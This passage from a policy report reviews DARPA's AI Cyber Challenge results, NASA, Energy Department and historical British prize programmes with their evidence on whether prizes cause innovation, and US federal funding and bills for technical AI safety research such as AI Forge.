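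|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 91% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 44% | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 54% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 95% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 89% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 43% | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta gained most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug's system was second-best at finding flaws, but a bug in how it submitted patches left the team in sixth place.

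Team Atlanta had planned for such failures. Its paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), lists two main design requirements: handling many projects at once and limiting the damage when any one part fails. Its system still missed every task from one of the Java projects.

Accuracy decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind. Its system was wrong more often than right, and it won the $1.5 million third prize instead of the $3 million second prize.

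To see how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried simple, existing tools on them. One was fuzzing, a decades-old technique that feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it fail. Under ideal laboratory conditions, a standard fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming assistant, patched 33 when given a proof of each flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that did only such basic tasks, but reliably throughout, would have finished in the top three.

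Reliability matters to users too, so it was right to reward it in the scoring. But a stalled system could lose days of points in the final, whereas an engineer might have restarted it quickly. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which technical methods work best, which is what researchers would most like to learn from such a contest.

### What the score missed

The formula gave full marks to any patch that passed the automatic tests. These were quite demanding, since a patch had to stop every proof of the flaw that any team or organiser had produced, and the program still had to work. But when reviewers read patches that had passed a similar set of checks, they found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a simple agent built for security work. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, while others changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests did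 not cover. Some of the patches behind DARPA's total of 43 patched flaws may be wrong in the same ways.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests look for ways to judge whether a patch is correct in this deeper sense. People could review every patch, but checking just the ones from these tools took two person-weeks. A sponsor could review only a random sample and make the penalty for a bad patch large enough to deter careless ones.

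They also want organisers to:

- Record what each system tried and why, so that researchers can explain its failures afterwards. DARPA's data served mainly for live monitoring and scoring.
- Enter simple baseline systems of their own, to show how much the teams' work adds.
- Add a track with small budgets, since few volunteer projects can spend hundreds of dollars on each task.
- Add a track for open-source AI models, which most finalists avoided because commercial ones were a safer bet.
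- Work with software maintainers from the start, so that the winning tools fit the way they work.

The baselines seem especially worthwhile. They are cheap (the Claude Code patches cost about $120), and without them people could easily mistake success on simple problems for a great advance.

### Better systems or better models?

AI models improved a lot between August 2024 and August 2025, so the systems might have done better in the final even if the teams had learned nothing. The best test would be to run the 2024 systems with 2025 models, and the 2025 systems with 2024 models, on the same flaws. The teams have published their code, so somebody could still do much of this.

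The evidence suggests that better models mattered more for patching flaws than for finding them. Claude Code had no special training in security and used a model from February 2025, yet it could patch about half the flaws once it had proof of them. Finding flaws depended more on older methods. Of the 54 flaws teams found, the standard fuzzer could find 32 without any language model. The other 22 mostly needed a model that could read the code, for example to build a valid PDF file that reached the flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug, which came second in finding flaws, relied mainly on fuzzing. One of the three models Team Atlanta used most, GPT-4o, had come out before the semifinal.

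The contest also changed. In the semifinal, teams worked in a tightly restricted computing environment and could earn points only for patching flaws they had found themselves. In the final, they had their own cloud computers, more money and several practice rounds. The semifinal rules in DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) also included a multiplier for diversity, which the final dropped, so teams had different reasons to pursue particular flaws. The organisers made many of the later flaws in the final easy to find because they wanted to test patching. The rise from 37% to 86% therefore reflects better models, better engineering, easier conditions and a different set of problems. Better models explain little of the ranking, since every finalist could use the same ones.

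### From planted flaws to live software

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software in everyday use. Each team could earn up to $200,000 in total and up to $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time this stage ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000. That averages $10,000 per flaw, a more realistic price than $152, though it still excludes the cost of developing the systems.

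The teams had to change their systems for this work. In the contest, a computer read the results, but maintainers needed reports they could understand. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices because the devices' software is usually available only as machine code. Its work with the health department has fixed many flaws, but operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA particularly wanted to help, have been slow to adopt the technology. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some firms thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission to use AI.

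AI companies were developing the same ability without a prize. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that can find serious software flaws, and OpenAI introduced a similar tool. So the contest may have brought automatic repair forward by only a year or two. Its more distinctive contribution is probably the free code, just as the Human Genome Project's was free data. Members of the finalist teams told Cybersecurity Dive that their systems are much cheaper to run than the big companies' models. They have an interest in making that claim, but anyone can download the systems and test it.

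## Whether prizes produce innovation: agency results and causal studies

Civilian agencies have mostly run prizes with less money and less publicity than DARPA's. At NASA and the Department of Energy, two of the most enthusiastic users of prizes, teams have met hard targets and private money has followed. It is much harder to tell what would have happened without the prizes. The studies that come closest to an answer use British records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and their findings appear at first to conflict.

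### What NASA paid for, and what nobody won

NASA started its Centennial Challenges in 2005, naming them after the centenary of the Wright brothers' first flight. Seven of the early contests offered about $10 million between them and paid out about $5.7 million:

| Challenge | Task | Offered | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 2006–2009 | Fly a rocket from one pad to another and back | $2 million | $2 million |
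| Moon digging, 2007–2009 | Dig up 150 kg of imitation Moon soil in half an hour | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Astronaut gloves, 2007 and 2009 | Make a stronger and more flexible glove | $650,000 | $550,000 |
| Efficient aircraft, 2011 | Fly 200 miles in two hours on a gallon of fuel per person, or the equivalent | $1.65 million | $1.47 million |
| Power beaming, 2005–2009 | Send a robot up a cable using power beamed from the ground | $2 million | $900,000 |
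| Strong tether, 2005–2011 | Make a cable far stronger for its weight than any on sale | $2 million | Nothing |
| Moon oxygen, 2005–2009 | Extract breathable oxygen from imitation Moon soil | $1 million | Nothing |

Teams won the contests that called for a clever device made from known parts. Peter Homer, an unemployed engineer in Maine, won $200,000 for a glove he had sewn at his dining table. Nobody won the cable contest, which needed a new material, or the oxygen contest, which needed a new chemical process. A company able to make such a cable could have sold it to many engineering firms, so NASA's $2 million gave it little extra reason to try. A lone inventor could not realistically have made one.

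The lunar lander contest is the best documented of the seven. In its harder version, a rocket had to stay in the air for at least three minutes, land on rocky ground, refuel and fly back. Two small companies, Masten Space Systems and Armadillo Aerospace, did this in 2009. Masten's rocket landed about 19 centimetres from its target on average and Armadillo's about 87, so Masten won $1 million and Armadillo $500,000.

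Luciano Kay, a researcher who studied the entrants, estimated that they spent about $20 million competing for the $2 million purse. According to Challenge Works's summary, Kay concluded that the contest had started new work in a narrow field where nobody was active. The earlier Ansari X Prize, a private $10 million award for a reusable crewed spacecraft, had instead sped up work already in progress.

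Kay had two cases and no comparison group, so these are informed judgements. The judgement about the lander seems broadly right, because the government had flown a rocket of this type in the 1990s and then dropped the idea, and there was little commercial demand. But Armadillo had already been building rockets that land upright to compete for the X Prize, so NASA's contest partly redirected a team that the earlier prize had helped bring together.

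The later results were also mixed. NASA engineers used a Masten rocket to test the landing system that later helped the Perseverance rover find a safe landing spot on Mars. Masten won a $76 million NASA contract in 2020 to deliver cargo to the Moon, but went bankrupt in 2022 and never flew the mission. Armadillo had shut down most of its work by 2013. The prize produced working rockets and useful experience, but neither winner became a lasting business.

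### What a tenfold return on a purse means

Private leverage is the money entrants or investors spend because of a prize, divided by the purse. By Kay's figures, it was about 10 for the lunar lander and slightly over 10 for the X Prize, whose teams spent more than $100 million. Kudymowa and colleagues found published figures from 2 to 50, which they had not checked. They guessed that large prizes typically attract between 2 and 10 times the purse.

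Published leverage figures tend to count everything the teams spent, including money they would have spent anyway. In the X Prize, for example, the software billionaire Paul Allen put more than $20 million into the winning spacecraft. The prize was only $10 million, so he presumably wanted the spacecraft for its own sake. If the prize only sped up existing work, as Kay concluded, its true leverage was below 10, though nobody knows by how much.

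In the simple contest model, teams together never spend more than the purse, so if they spend ten times as much, they must be after something else. The entrants Kay studied mentioned publicity, credibility, personal fulfilment and the hope of a market. This was especially true of newcomers to the field, who made up 18 of the 26 X Prize teams. An agency therefore can't assume that a $2 million purse will bring in $20 million for any problem. Where there are no customers and little publicity, entrants have only the purse to aim at, and leverage should be much lower.

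Leverage is a bargain for an agency's own budget, as agencies like to point out, but the money that teams spend is still a cost to the country. Teams in the lander contest spent $20 million, much of it on rockets that duplicated one another. To judge whether the contest was worthwhile, one should compare its results with that spending, not with NASA's $2 million. It may still have been worthwhile, since the losing teams learned something too.

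### The Energy Department's lamp and solar prizes

In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to offer what became the L Prize. The department promised $10 million for the first LED lamp that could replace an ordinary 60-watt bulb. The lamp had to match that bulb's light using less than 10 watts, last 25,000 hours and have a pleasant colour. Philips submitted 2,000 sample lamps in 2009 and won in August 2011, after about 18 months of testing. The department also offered $5 million for a replacement spotlight, but nobody won it.

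The department announced that replacing every 60-watt bulb in the country with the winning lamp would save Americans 35 terawatt-hours of electricity and $3.9 billion a year. These figures estimate the technology's potential savings rather than the prize's effect. The lamp cost up to $60 when it went on sale in 2012, although the department had hoped for about $22 in the first year. In 2013 Cree, a company that had not won the prize, brought out a 60-watt replacement for about $13.

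The law that created the prize also set efficiency standards that would push most incandescent bulbs off the market, so every manufacturer already had a strong reason to develop LEDs. The prize may have brought a very good lamp to market a little sooner. It may also have shown other companies what a good LED lamp had to do, at a time when many people disliked the energy-saving bulbs they had tried. Neither effect can be separated from the effect of the standards.

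The department's later American-Made programme gives money to many small teams instead of one large company. Each early round of its Solar Prize offered $3 million in cash. Twenty teams won $50,000 each for a promising idea, ten of them won another $100,000 each for a proof of concept, and two won a final $500,000 each for a prototype. Over all its rounds, the Solar Prize has paid $26 million to 140 teams, which went on to raise nearly $300 million. These totals come from sources tied to the programme, not from an independent evaluator.

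Dividing $300 million by $26 million gives 11.5, but this ratio isn't comparable to the lunar lander's, because the lander teams spent their money to win the prize and the solar teams raised theirs after winning. The solar teams may have raised it because they were good companies, which is also why the judges chose them. A few companies could also account for most of the total. If three had raised $70 million each, the other 137 would have averaged less than $700,000. Investors were also putting a lot of money into clean energy for much of this period, so solar companies that had never entered were raising more too.

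The programme could answer much of this from its own records, because its judges score the entries and a researcher could compare narrow winners with narrow losers. The economist Sabrina Howell made this comparison for the department's small-business grants in a 2017 study. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Howell concluded that the money helped companies by letting them build prototypes, and that the effect probably didn't come from the award signalling their quality. The Solar Prize also makes small early payments, so it may well work the same way. But Howell studied grants, so her estimate can't be assumed to hold for prizes.

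### A century of farm machinery

The most convincing evidence that inducement prizes cause innovation comes from the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, matches 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 to British patents. Versions of the paper reach different conclusions about redirected effort, and this report follows the published one. The detailed estimates come from a December 2011 working paper, whose abstract agrees with the published abstract on that point.

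The society announced a year ahead which machines it would reward and how. Its engineers then tested the entries on real farms, using a specially designed instrument for ploughs to measure how hard the horses had to pull. Judges withheld awards when no machine was good enough, and the society paid out only about three-quarters of the cash it offered. The cash prizes were modest, typically about a third of the price of one winning machine.

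From 1856 to 1872 the society awarded prizes on a three-year rotation. The first year's prizes went to equipment for tillage and drainage, the second year's to machines for growing and harvesting crops, and the third year's to machines that prepared crops for market or animal feed. A fixed rotation stops judges from choosing types of machine that are already improving fast. It also lets researchers compare patents for each type of machine in its prize years and in other years. If harvesting patents rise in harvesting years and fall back in between, while tillage patents rise in tillage years, a general boom in farming can't be the reason.

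| Change in the awards on offer | Effect over the whole century | Effect in the rotation years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash | 7% more entrants | 12% more entrants |
| One more gold medal | 53% more entrants | 144% more entrants |
| Twice as much cash | No detectable change in patents | Under 1% more patents |
| One more medal of any kind | No detectable change in patents | 8% more patents |
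| One more gold medal | No detectable change in patents | 16% more patents |

The study also separately counted patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a rough sign that the invention had some value. In the rotation years, an extra gold medal was associated with 23% more of these patents.

The prizes clearly attracted entrants, but the evidence that they led to more inventions is weaker. The effect on patents appears only in the seventeen rotation years, which the study treats as the only years in which the comparison is fair. The main finding is therefore based on ten types of machine over a short period.

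The finding that medals did more than cash, which prize designers quote most often, deserves some caution. The society offered only 16 gold medals in the years for which its prize lists survive, and it tended to offer cash for the same machines. After adjusting for the cash prizes, the 144% rise in entrants shrinks to about 11%, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a version with different controls gives a large effect again. The effect of gold medals on the number of patents remains after the same adjustment, at 12%, but the effect on renewed patents does not.

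A more robust finding is that doubling the number of cash awards attracted 23% more entrants, while raising their average value attracted no additional entrants. (Challenge Works gives the first figure as 33%, which appears to be the regression coefficient before conversion to a percentage.) Inventors apparently wanted to be able to advertise that they had won, and cared much less about the amount.

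### Were the inventors just moved around?

If a prize for ploughs only drew inventors away from threshing machines, farming gained little. Drafts of the study seem to have differed on whether such redirected effort explains the rise in invention. One abstract in circulation says that it partly does, but the published abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Economics of Innovation* (2012), says that it "cannot".

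The evidence for the stronger claim comes from people who appear in the records more than once. Of the 705 people who entered in the rotation years, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those switched to another type of machine. Repeat entrants were no more likely to switch when the prizes for other types were larger. The same was true of inventors who took out farming patents but never entered.

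An extra gold medal was also associated with 36% more renewed patents among people who had not entered the contests. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas suggest that everyone could learn from the prize list where better machines were wanted. If so, the prizes did more good than the entries show. But it is a little odd that the association was at least as strong among people who weren't competing for a medal as among everyone else, and something else may have increased patenting in those years.

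The study can't rule out that inventors changed the timing of their work. Suppose plough makers would normally file ten patents a year. If they know that ploughs come up every third year, they might file seven, seven and then sixteen. The total is still thirty, but the prize year is 60% above the normal ten. A fixed rotation makes such delays easier because inventors know when the next prize is due. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas acknowledge this problem, and also note that a show's publicity may have led inventors to patent things they would otherwise have left unpatented. On the other hand, they count only patents from the year of the show, so they miss any later inventions that the prizes inspired.

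### When inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent

The Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, also published lists of inventions it wanted and offered cash and medals for them. But it would not reward anything already patented, and winners had to give up any claim to a patent. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, used the society's records to see who accepted those terms.

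Between 1754 and 1782 the society offered about £150,000 in prizes but paid out only £28,000. More than half of the money paid went to the "polite arts", such as painting and drawing, and only 16% to manufacturing and mechanics, even as the Industrial Revolution was getting under way. In a sample of about 2,500 awards up to 1850, only 14.8% were for things that could have been patented.

Khan's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that an offer mainly attracts those with the least to lose by accepting it. An inventor who expected to earn £500 from a patent would not give up the patent for a £20 prize, but one whose idea would never sell had good reason to apply. The society voted to give the carpenter John Morris 20 guineas for improved window shutters, but he turned it down to take out a patent. Samuel Clegg patented a very profitable gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold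 medal to someone else for a small improvement to it.

The committees also chose their targets badly. In 1795 they were offering rewards for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning. Khan finds that medals tended to go to fields that produced fewer patents in later years. The society eventually came to support patents and lobbied for a better patent system.

This is a persuasive explanation of why the society's prizes missed the great inventions of the age. It is less informative about whether prizes cause innovation, because Khan studies which inventions won and does not estimate how many would have existed without the awards. The 14.8% figure also partly reflects the society's interest in watercolours. By the middle of the nineteenth century a patent could cost £120 in England alone, so some inventors with good ideas may have sought the society's money because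 they could not afford a patent. Khan accepts that the link between medals and less fruitful fields could have other explanations.

### Why the two societies had different results

The Royal Agricultural Society let inventors keep their patents. A medal for a reaper made its patent more valuable, because farmers trusted the society's tests. At the Royal Society of Arts, inventors had to give up the patent to receive a medal. Khan criticises the farm-machinery study because its inventors never had to choose between a patent and a prize. This is correct, but it limits the conclusions we can draw from the study more than it undermines the result. The farming evidence is about adding a prize to the patent system and Khan's is about replacing a patent with a prize, so they can both be right.

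*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) adds a third case, in which the awards were expected but carried no cash. At the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, juries gave medals to the best exhibits. In the following years, American patents rose about 40% more in the technologies that had won medals than in others on show. Moser and Nicholas attribute the difference to publicity.

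These medals rewarded inventions that already existed, so they worked more like recognition prizes. The juries may also have favoured promising technologies, although the study adjusts for earlier trends in patenting. Kudymowa and colleagues also found better evidence for recognition prizes than they had expected, including a large study in which scientific topics grew faster after someone won a prize for work on them. Attention seems to matter in all of these cases, but it can be wasteful, since drawing attention to one topic may take it away from another.

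### What a modern agency can take from this

Under American law, winners of federal prizes normally keep their inventions and can still sell them, as the Royal Agricultural Society's winners could. The problem Khan described returns when an agency makes entrants give their work away, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA paid generously, but a small prize with the same condition would probably attract people whose work had little commercial value. That isn't always bad, because some useful work has no commercial value, but the agency should expect it.

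The finding about medals is harder to apply to federal agencies. A gold medal from the Royal Agricultural Society was valuable because it was rare, tens of thousands of potential customers came to the show, and the tests were strict. Federal agencies now run so many competitions that few customers could name a winner. The society's tests cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, while its cash prizes over the whole century came to only about £13,000 in the prices of the time. An agency that cites the study to justify replacing cash prizes with certificates has missed most of what the society paid for.

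Howell's result instead supports giving money, since the department's small grants seem to have helped companies by paying for prototypes. A Victorian manufacturer could build a better plough in his own workshop within a year, but a start-up with an idea for a solar panel may need $100,000 before it has anything to show a judge. The right mix of money and prestige therefore probably depends on how much an entry costs to produce.

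Agencies should also be careful about using patents to measure success. Patents worked reasonably well as a measure for farm machinery, even though inventors patented fewer than a fifth of the machines they entered. But they would miss most of the value of a new test method, a shared dataset or free software.

### How little evaluation there has been

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that few federal prizes had been evaluated. The agencies' reports to OSTP do not supply the missing evaluations. In *Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams had argued that evaluation deserved much more attention. She wanted agencies to plan for a comparison when designing a prize, ideally by choosing the topics at random.

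In July 2026 Challenge Works wrote that robust evidence on the effects of prizes was still lacking, particularly for large modern ones. Its income comes from prizes, so it has no obvious reason to understate the evidence. Researchers have learned a good deal about contest rules from studies of Kaggle and TopCoder, but those studies compare one contest design with another, so they don't show whether an agency should have held a contest at all. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish the effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself, the one on farm machinery.

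Part of the difficulty is that each prize is a single event. Suppose 30% of suitable problems are solved within five years without a prize and 50% with one, which would be a very large effect. An agency that offered prizes for ten problems and left ten others alone would expect five solutions with prizes and three without, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. It would need about 90 problems in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. No single agency runs enough comparable contests, but the government as a whole might over several years, if agencies agreed to choose some topics by lottery and record what happened to the topics they left out.

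A cheaper option for an agency with a multi-stage prize is to track contestants who narrowly won or lost at each stage, which would give the Solar Prize dozens of comparisons. An agency with a few recurring topics could rotate them on a published schedule, as the Royal Agricultural Society did, and count results in the off years too, to learn whether the prize led to extra work or only delayed it. Either option would require keeping in touch with the losers for several years. Agencies rarely have a reason to do that, because their success stories don't include the losers.

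## Federal programmes and bills for technical AI safety research

Federal funding for technical AI safety research has been small and mostly short-term. NSF ran a $20 million grant programme in 2023 and 2024. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced a loose successor, AI Forge, to fund university research on understanding, controlling and protecting AI systems. By late November its websites listed no awards. Two bills in Congress would add prizes, but only one of them is mainly for safety.

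### NSF's first safety grants

In 2023 NSF joined with Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, to fund research on the safety of systems that learn from data. The programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, offered $20 million over two years, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each. NSF accepted applications for a second round until January 2024 but did not make the programme permanent. Afterwards, researchers who wanted NSF money for this work mostly had to compete with proposals on every other topic in computer science.

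### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives a practical reason for funding safety research. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it risky to use advanced AI in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The plan made three recommendations:

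- DARPA should lead a programme on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), AI control (keeping systems within their operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness (making systems work even when someone is trying to make them fail).
- OSTP should give the same three subjects priority in its next strategic plan for AI research.
- Several agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

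The plan also included a separate request that agencies develop better ways to evaluate AI. None of these items includes a funding amount, and a White House plan can't itself provide money.

Agencies acted on other parts of the plan more quickly. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), by January 2026 NSF had offered up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. It had also committed $75 million to a set of fully open AI models for science, with another $77 million from NVIDIA. The committee listed no new spending on interpretability, control or robustness. The open models may still help safety research, because researchers can study their inner workings without a company's permission.

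NIST revived a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium. It dropped "Safety" from the name and set up six working groups, including one on testing. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not yet published any record of what the consortium had achieved.

### How AI Forge works

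AI Forge is the programme that the Action Plan asked DARPA to lead. DARPA and NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of the three areas.

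The interpretability challenges are close to what academic safety researchers already study. One is to find methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision, reliably enough for an operator to predict what the model will do under stress. Another is to find the cause of failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, when investigators may not be able to see inside the model. A third is to automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones. The robustness challenges include training data that an attacker has secretly altered and attackers that use AI to probe a system thousands of times a second. The control challenges concern keeping systems within limits set by people, correcting them when they exceed those limits, and testing whether such measures work.

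DARPA chose a nonprofit, Riverside Research, to run the programme. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that operates the programme's website, describes how a project gets funded:

1. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, addressing one challenge.
2. A governing council picks the best abstracts, and those teams present their ideas at a "pitch day".
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
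4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities about their interest, gave a funding range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project and anticipated "several" awards a year. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million. The cap includes salaries and overheads but excludes cloud computing, which teams estimate separately. Because experiments on large models are expensive, a winning team's total support could be worth considerably more than its budget.

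Teams are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence so that other universities, companies and agencies can use it. This resembles the rule in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge that finalists publish their code. The expectation is probably less of a deterrent here, since academics usually want to publish and AI Forge pays them before they have a result.

The eligibility rules are more restrictive. Only universities and military academies can lead a project. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents and spend at least a fifth of their time on the work. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval. National laboratories can't participate, and companies can join only as partners of a university. These rules are unsurprising for a defence programme, but they exclude some strong candidates. Much interpretability research comes from companies and independent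 nonprofits, and a foreign postdoctoral researcher would need a colleague to lead the project, however good their idea.

### No awards by late November

Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's call in June, and the first cycle closed in August, on the 24th according to Granted AI. Late that month the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's page listed no awards in late October, and neither did the forum's home page a month later. The council may have chosen teams without announcing them, or may still be negotiating. The home page also carried a promise of a new schedule on October 23, which was still there on November 25.

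DARPA said it would revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle, which replace the original 15. The new list adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers checking scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds that of their examiners and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

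Frequent revision makes sense because a list of weaknesses in AI models could be out of date within a year. But a university may need more than six months to hire people and build expertise, and a team that loses in one cycle may find its challenge gone by the next. The BRAIN Initiative, by contrast, kept its priorities for a decade. AI Forge could get some of that stability by keeping its broad areas fixed and changing only the problems within them, which is roughly what the second list does.

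### Is this safety research?

The three original areas are all central to technical AI safety, and the report discusses systems that deceive their evaluators or pursue goals their operators did not intend. However, the purpose is narrower than the methods, since DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. The original challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment was even based on the premise that the military benefits outweigh the risks.

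The nanotechnology initiative similarly justified its risk research as a way to bring products to market faster. Research done for that reason can still be good, and a method that detects deception in a military system would probably work in a civilian one. The difficulty would come if research showed that a type of system is too unreliable to deploy, because AI Forge's thirteen listed government sponsors, nearly all of them military or intelligence bodies, want systems they can use. Open licences provide some protection because they make it easier for people outside the programme to use and check the work.

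### A prize bill with room for safety

The AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026 (S. 3809 in the Senate and H.R. 7434 in the House) would direct NSF to run prize competitions in AI, each worth at least $1 million. Its bipartisan sponsors are Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. According to *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Booker's office, NSF would consult other agencies, choose the problems, and set a target, a measure of success and a way of checking entries for each.

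Most of the suggested topics are uses of AI, in fields such as health, energy and materials science. The summary also mentions problems with AI systems themselves, such as reducing bias, showing where content came from, and explainability, which overlaps with interpretability. NSF could therefore run several safety prizes under the bill, or none. Cancer is the only topic with its own prize amount, which would be at least $10 million.

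NSF can already offer prizes of this size under the 2010 prize law, but the bill would require it to. The $1 million minimum would be more than twelve times the median federal purse in 2018. The summary doesn't specify a sum for the programme, although the bill would let NSF raise funds from companies, charities and other agencies. Since an agency can't announce a prize under the general law until it has the whole purse, NSF might have to choose topics that donors like. A cancer prize would be easier to fund with donations than a prize for explaining a model's internal computations.

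The bill would also require NSF to post the competitions on Challenge.gov, which closed seven weeks after the senators introduced the bill. That requirement would be easy to amend. A bigger obstacle is that Congress has shown little urgency. A 2024 version lapsed when that Congress ended, and in June 2026 the American Institute of Physics's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the Senate bill after its introduction on February 9.

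### A smaller bill devoted to safety

Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025 (S. 3336) on December 3, 2025. It would have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions on interpretability and adversarial robustness. According to the legislative tracker congress.wiki, the bill would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, or an average of $2 million a year. The department could hire contractors to design the competitions and run them in several phases. It would have to start the first competitions within 270 days and report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first competition, with recommendations for next steps.

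The research would have to concern AI systems in commercial or wide use. This keeps entrants from solving a simplified version of the problem, but it gives an advantage to anyone with good access to commercial models. An academic team can send such a model inputs and study its answers, but it can't study the model's internal workings unless the company allows it or has published the model.

The bill's $10 million, about a third of the AI Cyber Challenge's prize money, would fund a modest series of contests. The bill would only authorise this spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. As of late May 2026, the tracker showed no action since the day the bill was introduced. Unless they pass in the next few weeks, both prize bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

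### How the sums compare

CSET's count of federal prizes makes the government look more active in technical AI safety than it has been. The 27 AI and cybersecurity competitions of 2024 offered about $36 million, and the AI Cyber Challenge may account for most of that. That contest wasn't designed to make AI systems themselves easier to understand or control, so probably only a small part of the prize money was for technical AI safety.

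Private funders have provided more money, more quickly. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Schmidt Sciences announced a $10 million programme at about the same time. AI companies also spend a great deal on their own safety research, though they rarely publish the amounts.

| | Money | How much concerns AI safety | Status |
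|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over two years | All | Closed after two rounds |
| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Nearly all, for national security | No awards listed by late November 2026 |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | At least $1 million per prize | Up to NSF | Not passed |
| Reliable AI Research Act | $10 million over five years | All | Not passed |
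| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million over five months | All | Private funding |

Neither DARPA nor NSF gives a total budget for AI Forge in its announcement. If "several" awards means five, and each costs $1.5 million, the programme would spend $7.5 million a year on projects, plus computing. The $7.5 million is less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy planned to give away in five months.

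Besides AI Forge, DARPA funds another programme to make AI reliable, AI Quantified, which looks for ways to guarantee how well an AI system will perform. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that one contractor's share of it was worth $3.7 million. Even several such programmes would be small compared with the more than $2 billion that DARPA invested in AI from 2018 under a single campaign, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

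### Two proposals for spending more

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, has published two detailed proposals. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed a consortium led by DARPA and NSF. The government would pay for staff, companies would contribute models, computing credits and engineers, and universities would supply researchers. The proposal appeared six weeks before the Action Plan and looks very much like AI Forge, but several groups were making similar suggestions at the time, so the resemblance doesn't show that one led to the other.

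Kraprayoon would have let companies keep full commercial rights to the results, with the government free to use the work for its own purposes, whereas AI Forge prefers open licences. Keeping commercial rights gives companies more reason to contribute their best models, but open licences make the research more useful to everybody else. Since AI Forge depends on companies for its largest models, its managers may eventually have to accept less open licences to get access to them.

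Kraprayoon also proposed a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including a budget for small, fast grants. Some fellows would do research and others would spend a fixed term awarding the grants, which would bring people who know the field into government. Without new money from Congress, agencies could start with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million and move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds into safety and security. Civilian agencies have reported roughly $3 billion a year of AI research, so even 5% would be about $150 million, many times the likely cost of AI Forge. Supporters of the AI research that lost funding would surely object.

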